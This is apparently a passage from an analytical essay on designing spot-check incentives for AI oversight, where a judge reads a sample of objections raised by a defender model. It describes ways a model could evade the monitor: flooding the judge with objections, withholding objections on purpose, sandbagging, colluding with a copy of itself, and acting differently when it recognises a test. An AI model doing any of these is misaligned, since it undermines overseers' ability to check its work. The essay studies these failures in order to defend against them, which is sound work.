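This way of thinking about punishment comes from economics. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as choices the public makes, partly through its spending on police and courts. Crime does harm, but fighting it costs money, so the optimal amount of crime is above zero, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. A team with a scarce judge should likewise expect to tolerate some meritless objections.

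The calculations so far treat the checking rate as fixed. In an inspection game, the checker also decides how often to check, and each check carries a penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to two models. A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to have it checked. The solver gets a reward r_A if it behaves well or nobody audits it, and r_M if an audit catches it misbehaving. Misbehaving also gives it a benefit Ω, which stands for whatever in ordinary training favours persuasive wrong answers. The auditor gains r_catch for catching misbehaviour, loses r_audit for every audit, and loses a further r_fp if the audited solver turns out to have behaved well.

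The solver is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving when the audit rate times its potential loss, r_A − r_M, equals Ω. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when its expected reward for catches equals its expected costs. Solving these two conditions gives the equilibrium rates:

Share of good behaviour = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

Audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

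The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose the penalty goes up. At the old audit rate, misbehaving is no longer worthwhile, so the solver behaves. The auditor then finds nothing and audits less. Once audits are rare enough, misbehaving becomes worthwhile again. The two sides balance at the rate of misbehavior that makes the auditor just willing to audit, and that rate depends only on the auditor's gains and losses. Game theorists had long known this result as the paradox of penalties.

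To match the running example, let the solver be a defender that chooses between sound and meritless objections, and the auditor a judge that earns 4 points for catching a meritless one, loses 1 point for reading any objection, and loses 1 more if the objection was sound. The share of sound objections is then (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 60%. If Ω is 1 and the defender stands to lose 5 points, the judge reads 20% of objections. Doubling the defender's potential loss to 10 cuts the judge's reading to 10% and leaves the share of sound objections at 60%. Raising the judge's reward for a catch from 4 to 9 increases the share of sound objections to 80%.

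A judge that makes mistakes has to check more often. In Agarwal and colleagues' extended version, the audit rate is divided by the difference between how often the judge condemns bad behaviour and how often it condemns good behaviour. If a judge rejects 80% of meritless objections and 20% of sound ones, the difference is 0.6, so the 20% audit rate rises to 33%. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the difference is 0.2 and the audit rate rises to 100%.

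Real behaviour may not settle at this equilibrium, because it is not stable and two learning systems can keep circling it. Agarwal and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments on people in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but reduced offending more than predicted. Heavier penalties may therefore work somewhat better than the formulas suggest.

The paradox also disappears if the checker can't cut back on checking. A human judge who reads 200 turns whatever the last 200 contained is closer to Becker's fixed probability than to an inspection game. The danger arises when the judge is a model that is rewarded for catches and penalized for reading, or when a team sees a run of clean results and gives the judge other work.

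### Committing to a checking plan

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games, which model this kind of commitment, for AI oversight. In these games, the defender first commits to a random pattern of checks, then the attacker observes the pattern and picks the most attractive target. Such games have helped schedule patrols for the US Coast Guard and at Los Angeles airport. Kim and colleagues mainly want to apply them to the people and institutions around a model, such as workers who might corrupt its training data. They concede that an attacker rarely knows the whole plan, but argue that a plan that works against an attacker who knows it should also work against one who knows less.

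The same reasoning shows how to divide the judge's 200 readings. Suppose 200 of the flagged turns concern concealment, where a meritless objection is worth 4 points to the defender, and the other 800 concern routine matters, where it is worth 1 point. If the judge reads a fifth of each group, the penalty has to be 21 points to deter meritless objections about concealment. If the judge instead reads about 85 of the concealment turns and 115 of the routine ones, a penalty of 7.7 points is enough to deter meritless objections in both groups.

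### An experiment with a solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. One copy, the solver, wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Training alternated between the two, and after each round a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced good results.

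The "hallucination" rate was the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. With the controller, it fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on held-out problems. The best comparison run, which kept one set of rewards throughout, ended at 59.8%, so the controller run's final rate was 52% lower. The result comes from a single training run of each kind.

Part of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. This was mostly sensible. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every problem. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver submitted fewer wrong programs than the comparison models, but it also solved fewer problems than one of them.

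The comparison run with fixed rewards is more relevant to a judge's incentives. Midway through that run, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the programs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little reason to keep checking, as the inspection game predicts. That can't fully explain it, because the solver still submitted wrong programs in about 60% of held-out samples at the end. The auditor's rewards look like a simpler cause, since it lost 2 points for a badly formed test and 1 for wrongly failing a correct program, but none for failing to report a bug. A team that trains a model to judge objections could easily make the same mistake of not penalizing silence.

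The experiment doesn't test the paradox of penalties itself, since the controller changed many rewards at once and no run varied only the solver's penalty. It also provides little evidence about rare checks, because the researchers ran every submitted program against known tests and so always had the right answer during training.

### Audits or typed claims?

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) used random audits with a rate and penalty much like those in the deterrence condition. One GPT-4.1 agent, the Trader, proposed financial trades, and another, the Risk Manager, approved or rejected them. The Trader could attach up to four typed claims, which software can check: the trade's purpose, whether its risk was within the limit, whether its exposure was within the limit, and the Trader's confidence. With probability q, an audit compared some or all of the claims with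 the truth. The Trader gained V from an approval and lost L if its claims failed an audit.

About half the proposals were borderline, meaning that they obeyed the limits but came close to them. These are the results for borderline proposals when an audit checked all four claims:

| Audit rate | Combined payoff with typed claims | Combined payoff without claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.64 | 0.24 |
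| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Nearly all the difference in approval rates came from the typed claims. With them, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of borderline proposals at every audit rate, including zero, and fewer than 1% of its approvals broke the limits. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when there was always an audit. Adding audits slightly lowered the combined payoff because each audit subtracted from it.

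The tests of different penalties support the same conclusion. At an audit rate of 30%, p can't exceed 0.3, so deterrence requires V to be at most 30% of V + L, ignoring small differences in the effort of writing claims. Only one of the three settings met that condition.

| Gain V | Penalty L | p(V + L) at most | Is this at least V? | Approvals that broke the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
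| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | No | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | No | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.0% |

If the Trader had been calculating its expected payoff, it should have misreported freely in the first two settings, but it seems not to have. When audits checked only one claim, none failed, yet bad approvals stayed at 0.6%. Bad approvals were about as rare with no audits at all, so more likely GPT-4.1 mostly reported honestly and the approval rule filtered out the rest. Bańka and Chudziak instead attribute the result to deterrence by the threat of a spot check.

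The experiment's design partly explains the size of the benefit. The Risk Manager's rules required it to reject borderline proposals that had no typed claims, and all the borderline proposals were acceptable. The Trader also never explained itself in ordinary prose in any condition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of checkable claims from the effect of giving more information.

An objection log contains some claims that software can check, such as quotations from earlier turns. Suppose software checks caught half of the 400 meritless objections and none of the sound ones. The judge could then read a quarter of the remaining 800, and the overall chance of catching a meritless objection would rise from 16% to 60%. The penalty needed would fall from 5.25V to 0.67V, and an honest objector's expected loss would fall from 0.21V to about 0.03V.

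### Audits of people

The best evidence that announced checks change behaviour comes from research on people. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Before construction, randomly chosen villages learned that their chance of a government audit had risen from about 4% to 100%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had cost, then compared that estimate with the village's reported spending.

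Missing spending fell from 27.7% of the total to 19.2%. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money was still missing. An audit didn't mean that anyone would be caught and punished. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In terms of the deterrence condition, the reading rate was 1 but p was much lower. A team whose judge reads every flagged turn will have the same problem if the judge can't tell sound objections from meritless ones.

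Penalties mattered too. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%. Some of the misconduct may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. Project officials' relatives got more of the jobs in audited villages. Similarly, if a judge checks only objections, a defender or examinee may turn to something the judge doesn't check, such as long, evasive answers.

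*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Under that system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings to check the auditors' work. The auditors knew the rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy.

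False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The 20% rate happens to match the share of flagged turns that the judge reads in the running example, but the result doesn't show that checking a fifth is enough. The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it didn't isolate the effect of the checks. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution when the accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay also had an effect.

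Pay varied only mildly with accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. Duflo and colleagues based it on each auditor's average error over many readings, which avoids punishing anyone heavily for a single disputed result. A team could pay or score an independent defender the same way. It could also copy the random assignment by not letting whoever trains the examinee choose its defender.

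### Do these incentives reach a model?

The village officials and pollution auditors knew about the checks beforehand and had money or reputations to lose, but a model in a questioning session may have neither. Its weights usually stay fixed during the session, so a penalty recorded afterwards will change how it behaves next time only if someone trains it on the result. The team can replace a defender that has a bad record, but that changes which model raises objections, not how any model behaves.

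One possible way to make the spot-check rate affect a model's behaviour is to tell the model the rate, for example that a judge will read 20% of its objections and that each rejected one will lower its score. This can work only if the model believes the statement and either cares about the score or has learned to act as if it did. The Trader's behaviour doesn't settle whether models respond this way, because Bańka and Chudziak don't report whether they told it the audit rate. A team could test this by running the same sessions with stated rates of 0%, 20% and 100% and counting meritless objections. It should also include sessions with no stated rate, because any mention of checking may make a model behave as if it were in a test. If the model objects carefully only when the prompt mentions a judge, its behaviour in those sessions is a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

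The other route is training, and Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense. A model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes it more likely to do it, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A model trained this way needs no announcement, but it has to be penalized during training, and rare checks produce few penalties. In the running example, over 20,000 turns, the judge would reject 64 meritless objections out of 400, along with 24 sound ones.

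The signal is also noisy. Suppose the penalty is 8V, well above the 5.25V minimum. A meritless objection loses 0.44V on average, but each one either gains V or loses 8V, so the average loss is twice its standard error only after about 225 of them. If the judge read 1% of the flagged turns instead of 20%, a penalty of 179V would produce the same average loss, but it would take about 5,300 meritless objections for training to show it as clearly. A person who knows the rate and the penalty can calculate the average without experiencing a spot-check or a penalty.

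Under some training methods, making the penalty larger has no effect. Agarwal and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task, eight in their case. In its usual form, it scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in eight makes a meritless objection and the other seven make none and get zero reward. The attempt with the objection scores +2.65 if the judge misses it and −2.65 if the judge catches it, regardless of the sizes of V and L. Training then discourages the objection only if the judge catches it more than half the time. At a catch rate of 16%, training would encourage meritless objections even if the penalty were a million times V.

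A team can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation. The size of the penalty then matters again, but the noise remains. The team can also give no reward or penalty for objections the judge hasn't read. With a judge who rejects 80% of meritless objections, four out of five of the meritless objections it reads then get a penalty, though there are only 200 readings to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar rule in a protocol they haven't tested, under which nobody may record an unjudged answer as correct.

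Sessions the team builds itself provide a better training signal. If the team plants the faulty questions and knows what happened in each scenario, software can score nearly every objection without a judge. With such frequent checks, the penalty can be small, so honest objectors lose little. The defender may still learn to recognise these sessions and behave differently in real ones, so the team should use some of the judge's 200 readings to compare its behaviour in the two.

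## Too many objections and too few

The penalties calculated so far assume 1,000 flagged turns, but the objecting side controls that number. The judge can read only 200 turns however long the log gets, so each added objection lowers the chance that the judge checks any particular one. A defender floods the log when it objects so often that the judge can check only a small share of the objections.

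If the defender in the running example makes 5,000 objections instead of 1,000, the spot-check rate falls from 20% to 4%. The judge still rejects only 80% of the meritless objections it reads, so its chance of catching any given one falls from 16% to 3.2%. If V is the defender's gain from a meritless objection that nobody catches, the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 5.25V to about 30V. With N objections (N above 200), the smallest penalty that works is (N/160 − 1)V, so it rises by V for every 160 extra objections.

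| Flagged turns | Spot-check rate | Smallest penalty that works | Sound objections the judge reads, if all the added ones are meritless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5.25V | 120 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 11.5V | 60 |
| 5,000 | 4% | 30.25V | 24 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 61.5V | 12 |

Flooding can spread if each session has its own defender. With the penalty fixed at 5.25V, a defender who raises a meritless objection breaks even on average when 1,000 turns are flagged, but gains 0.8V on average when 5,000 are. So once some defenders have pushed the total past 1,000, the others gain by raising meritless objections too.

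The questioner also benefits from the flood of objections, because the judge is less likely to review the sound ones against its questions. At 5,000 flagged turns, the chance of catching a faulty question falls from 12% to 2.4%, and the penalty needed to deter the questioner rises from 7.3 to about 41 times what it gains from asking one.

Flooding is easy to notice. If the judge reads a random 200 of the 5,000 objections, it will uphold about 54, compared with 112 in a normal log. But the team won't know which of the unread objections are sound.

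### Flooding by accident

A defender can flood the log without meaning to. Under strict waiver, it has good reason to object to everything that might be faulty. In the running example, Wagner's instruction to look for false premises would produce about 11,500 flagged turns, more than most deliberate flooders would need, and reduce the spot-check rate to 1.7%.

Bennett makes a similar distinction among lawyers. He writes that some obstruct the other side to win a war of attrition, and others do it "simply because it's how they were taught". Their motive makes little difference to the penalty, because Rule 30(d)(2) lets a court penalise anyone who "impedes, delays, or frustrates" the fair questioning of a witness, and Bennett ruled that he didn't have to find bad faith first.

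A team questioning a model should care why a defender objects too often, because a penalty that stops a deliberate flooder will make an honest defender object too little. To find out, the team could suspend waiver in a random half of the sessions and tell the defender in those sessions that it can raise any objection later. An over-cautious defender should then object less, while one that benefits from unread objections has no reason to change.

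Objecting too often is also easier to fix than objecting too rarely. If the questioner keeps using the word "hide", one standing objection, logged once, can cover every later use.

### Caps and retained challenges

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of objections per session. A cap of three would limit the 500 sessions to 1,500 flagged turns, which keeps the spot-check rate above 13% and the necessary penalty below 8.4V. But some sessions contain more faulty questions than others. If the objections in the running example are spread randomly across sessions, a cap of three blocks about 100 of them, about 60 of which are sound. A questioner could also use up the cap on purpose by asking three clumsy questions early and saving the loaded ones for later.

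Several sports use a milder rule, under which a team keeps its right to challenge as long as its challenges succeed. Major League Baseball adopted this rule in 2026 for balls and strikes, the umpire's calls on pitches the batter doesn't swing at. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and a camera system then checks it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call.

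Players have not flooded baseball's automated ball-strike (ABS) system with challenges. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports 10,557 challenges over the season, or 4.35 per game, of which 54% succeeded. In the first three weeks, players challenged only 2.6% of ball-and-strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season to mid-June, no team made more than nine challenges in a game.

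The rule works because the camera system produces a ruling almost immediately, in 15 seconds at most according to Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026). A judge of AI questioning rules after the sessions have ended and reads only a fifth of the objections, so the software couldn't determine whether to let the defender keep its allowance.

A cheap model could give provisional rulings during the session. Suppose it upholds 80% of sound objections and 20% of meritless ones, and the defender loses the right to object after two rejections. In a long enough session, a defender that makes only sound objections could make ten on average. One that makes only meritless objections could make 2.5 on average, or 1,250 over all 500 sessions, so it couldn't reach 5,000. The defender in the running example, which makes both kinds, would have about 80 objections blocked, which is only slightly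 better than the cap of three.

Cricket also limits reviews, but if the ball-tracking system finds that a decision was too close to overturn, the umpire's decision stands and the team keeps its review. Such cases are common in baseball's older video reviews, which cover plays such as whether a runner was safe. KSL reports that 610 of the 1,294 reviews that teams requested in 2026 failed, and in 367 of those the video wasn't clear enough to overturn the call. If doubtful cases are as common in an objection log, a rule that counts every rejection against the defender will mostly punish it for reasonable doubts. The judge should be able to reject an objection without reducing the defender's allowance.

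Tennis has largely given up challenges, and cameras now call the lines at most big tournaments. Defector suggests the same logic applies to baseball, since a machine that can correct the umpire could make the call in the first place. In AI questioning, software can catch a misquotation, so nobody needs to use an objection on it, but it is harder to automate the judgment that a question is argumentative.

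### Charges and suspensions

A charge for each rejected objection is difficult to set in advance. Suppose the team expects 5,000 objections and sets the charge at 30.25V, but the defender makes only 1,000. The judge now reads a fifth of them and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones it reads. The defender then loses 0.25V on average even for an objection it knows is sound, so it does best to make no objections.

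The team can avoid this by announcing the formula (N/160 − 1)V beforehand and calculating the charge once the log is closed. A meritless objection then breaks even however many there are, and a sound one gains 0.75V. Adding a small margin to the charge would make meritless objections lose value. The scheme works only if the team has a fair estimate of V and of the judge's error rates, and if the defender responds to the charge. It is also unfair if one defender files so many objections that the charge rises for everyone.

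Another option is to suspend anyone who keeps making bad objections. The EU's Digital Services Act requires this of online platforms, which receive large numbers of reports about illegal content and appeals against their decisions. Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, covers people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" reports or appeals. After a warning, the platform must stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period.

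Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 records 67 users suspended for repeatedly filing unfounded legal notices. For up to six months, Google closes their requests without assessing them. On Google Shopping, it suspended the right to appeal 40,355 times. YouTube doesn't restrict appeals, and Google Maps and Google Play don't accept repeat appeals, so Google doesn't need to suspend appeal rights there.

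Comparing these counts with other companies' figures would be unwise. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the eight largest social media platforms in the EU after the European Commission had standardised their transparency reports. All eight still had data quality problems, and some platforms' reports contradicted the information they gave in the EU's public database.

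Suspension discards good complaints along with bad ones. Google reversed its decision in 73% of the Shopping appeals where it either upheld or reversed that decision. Suspended users presumably win much less often, but Google doesn't look at anything they send during the suspension.

With a weak judge, the team will also suspend the wrong defenders. Suppose it suspends any defender that loses at least three of its first five rulings. A defender that makes only sound objections has a 6% chance of suspension. The defender in the running example, 60% of whose objections are sound, has a 39% chance. Suspending defenders only for manifestly unfounded objections would help if the judge can recognize them. The examinee also needs another defender during the suspension, or the questioner can ask the examinee anything without risking an objection.

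### Sampling by objector

If the team uses several defenders, it can divide the judge's readings equally among them instead of drawing from one pool. Suppose ten defenders cover 50 sessions each, and the judge can read 200 objections in total. Nine of the defenders make 100 objections each, and the tenth objects to all 2,000 of its questions. With a single pool of 2,900 objections, the spot-check rate falls to 7% for everyone. With 20 readings per defender, the rate stays at 20% for the nine and falls to 1% for the tenth.

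A rate of 1% won't deter any single objection, but the judge will reject 15 or 16 of the flooder's 20, compared with about nine for each of the others. The team can then put the flooder's remaining objections last in the queue. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar approach for people who label training data, with more checks on those who behave unusually and enough randomness that nobody can predict the checks.

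This fails if all ten defenders raise too many objections, since none of them will stand out. Kim and colleagues list collusion among labellers as an open problem for their proposal. Ten copies of the same model wouldn't need to collude, because they would probably all react to the same instructions alike. The team should count the copies as one objector.

### Reasons to stay silent

Under-flagging, which means deliberately leaving faulty questions without an objection, is harder to notice than flooding because it leaves nothing in the log. One motive is to save a limited allowance of objections. KSL's figures on baseball challenges illustrate this. In each of the first three innings, teams made about 1,005 challenges over the season and won 61% of them. In the ninth inning, usually the last, they made 1,366 and won 40%. Players' eyesight doesn't get worse during a game, so the likely explanation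 is that teams challenge only near-certain cases early on and use their remaining challenges on doubtful ones later.

Baseball Reference's figures fit this explanation. In the ninth inning, teams with both challenges left won 36% of the challenges they made, while teams with one left won 46%. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have", meaning they should be surer of a challenge when less depends on it.

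Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, estimates how many runs players lose through this restraint. It adds up the runs a player could have gained by challenging every wrong call against him while his team had challenges left. The average catcher gained 40% of that total. Some of the other 60% was lost because catchers didn't notice the wrong calls, so saving challenges doesn't account for all of it. But Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay batted 686 times without challenging a call, and he has said he would consider making a challenge in the World Series.

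A defender may also stay silent to keep the judge from reading a weak answer. If the judge reads 150 flagged turns and 50 unflagged ones, an objection raises the answer's chance of being read from about 0.3% to 15%. When the examinee has given an evasive answer to a badly worded question, the defender may therefore prefer not to object to the question. This motive gets stronger as the team concentrates its readings on flagged turns.

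A defender may also sandbag, holding back an objection in case the session goes badly. Waiver mostly removes this motive, except for flaws that the defender can never waive, such as hidden instructions in an exhibit. The team could accept late objections to those flaws but record when the defender first had the exhibit.

Opponents who expect to meet again may tolerate each other's faults. In Security National Bank, the bank's lawyer never asked the court to penalise Abbott's lawyer. Bennett guessed that this was because the bank's lawyer had other cases against her over the same bacterium and didn't want to damage the relationship. Abbott and its lawyer also had all the information he needed to prove that the formula was defective. Bennett mentions other possible explanations, including that lawyers have become numb to obstruction, but doesn't settle which is right.

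Two models that question each other in 500 sessions don't build a relationship like this if they remember nothing between sessions. But training can have a similar effect. If the team rewards both sides for finishing sessions quickly, the questioner may learn not to dispute objections and the defender may learn not to make them.

If the questioner and defender are copies of one model, the defender is likely to find the questioner's wording natural, because it would have written the same question itself. It may also be too lenient if the model has learned to favour its own output. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a solver and its auditor may collude, and they cite older work in economics that proposed paying enforcers enough to make collusion unprofitable. A higher reward for sound objections might discourage collusion, but it can't help a defender that doesn't recognise the fault.

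### Finding the faults nobody flagged

The judge can look for under-flagging by reading a random sample of unflagged turns, but it has to read many turns to find each fault. The team can instead plant faulty questions and count how many the defender flags, which requires no reading by the judge. If the defender flags 75 of 100 planted faults, its catch rate is 75%, give or take 8 points. The planted faults should have the same mix as those the questioner produces, or the rate will be misleading. The team should also plant them near the end of a session or put them to a copy of the examinee, so that they don't affect later answers.

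To find out why the defender stayed silent, the team can return to a saved state from just before the planted question, give the defender an unlimited allowance and run it again several times. If the defender now objects, it probably noticed the fault the first time but was saving its allowance. If it objects only when told that the judge will read the turn anyway, it was probably trying not to attract attention. If it never objects, it most likely didn't see the fault.

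Planted faults can't show how many real ones slipped through if the real ones are harder to spot. For that, the team can have a second defender check all 20,000 questions without seeing the first one's objections. Call the two defenders A and B. In the running example, A flags 600 faulty questions. Suppose B flags 480, and 360 of these are among A's 600. A therefore caught 360 of the 480 faults that B found, or 75%. If A is just as good at catching the faults that B didn't find, its 600 are 75% of the total:

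Estimated total = 600 × 480 / 360 = 800

A and B found 720 different faults between them, so both missed about 80. Ecologists use this method, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate depends on A and B missing faults independently, and they probably won't. Suppose 400 of the 800 faults are obvious and 400 are subtle. A catches 95% of the obvious ones and 55% of the subtle ones, while B catches 90% and 30%. They still flag 600 and 480, but they have 408 in common, so the formula gives a total of 706. The team would conclude that both missed 34 faults, when both missed 128. If B were a copy of A and flagged the same 600, the formula would give 600, and the team would conclude that no faults had been missed.

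Doing the calculation separately for obvious and subtle faults gives the right answer in this example, 400 of each. The team can't always tell in advance which faults are subtle, but it can group them by ground. It can also use planted faults to test whether A and B catch faults independently. If they do, B should catch the same share of the faults A missed as of those A caught. Kim and colleagues also suggest comparing labellers with one another, which has the same weakness if the labellers make the same mistakes.

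The formula also needs counts of sound objections, but both defenders' lists include meritless ones. Suppose B flags 800 turns, including its 480 sound objections, and a reliable judge reads 100 of them at random. The judge finds about 60 sound, and the software looks up how many of those A also flagged. If A flagged 45, its catch rate is 75%, give or take 11 points. Taking A's 600 sound objections as known, the total number of faults is between 700 and 940, so A missed between 100 and 340. This estimate uses half of the judge's budget and still leaves a wide range, but it would expose a defender that was missing most of the faults.

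### Limiting both at once

Any deterrent to objecting reduces flooding but also discourages sound objections. A defender trained mainly on penalties for rejected objections might stop objecting, much as a solver that Agarwal and colleagues trained without an auditor ended up declining to answer almost every problem.

Planted questions are the best way to resolve this conflict, because the team can plant sound questions along with the faulty ones and count both missed faults and mistaken objections. With 100 of each kind of question, a defender that objects to everything makes 100 mistakes, and so does one that never objects. A defender that objects to 75 of the faulty questions and two of the sound ones makes 27.

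The team should deduct more for flagging a sound question than for missing a faulty one, though, because sound questions outnumber faulty ones by 24 to 1 in the running example. If the defender starts flagging 10% of sound questions instead of 2%, it adds about 1,500 meritless objections to the log, while catching 83% of faulty questions instead of 75% adds only 64 sound objections. But the difference in deductions shouldn't be so large that the defender does best by never objecting.

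An allowance of objections with provisional rulings works well with planted questions. The software already has the right ruling on each planted question, so when the defender makes a sound objection to one, the software can immediately add that objection back to the allowance. Once the allowance is used up, the software can put further objections on a second list, which the judge reads only if there is time. This keeps the log short, and the defender has less reason to save its objections because the extra ones are still recorded.

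A cap shouldn't be combined with strict waiver. A defender that has used its three objections by question 15 would, through no fault of its own, lose the right to complain about anything the questioner asks in the remaining 25 questions. The same would happen to a suspended defender. So the team should either lift waiver whenever the defender can't object, or count the objections on the second list as made in time.

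For the most important sessions, the team could add a second defender, B, built on a different model and with its own allowance and share of the judge's readings. In the independent example above, B would find 120 of the 200 faults that A missed. It would also make 320 meritless objections, so the team might send B's objections to the judge only when they concern answers that the team's conclusions rely on.

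Some faults would still get past both defenders, and the team can't plant a kind of fault it hasn't thought of. The judge might find such a fault in the random sample of unflagged turns. If so, the team should plant more questions with the same kind of fault in the next batch of sessions.
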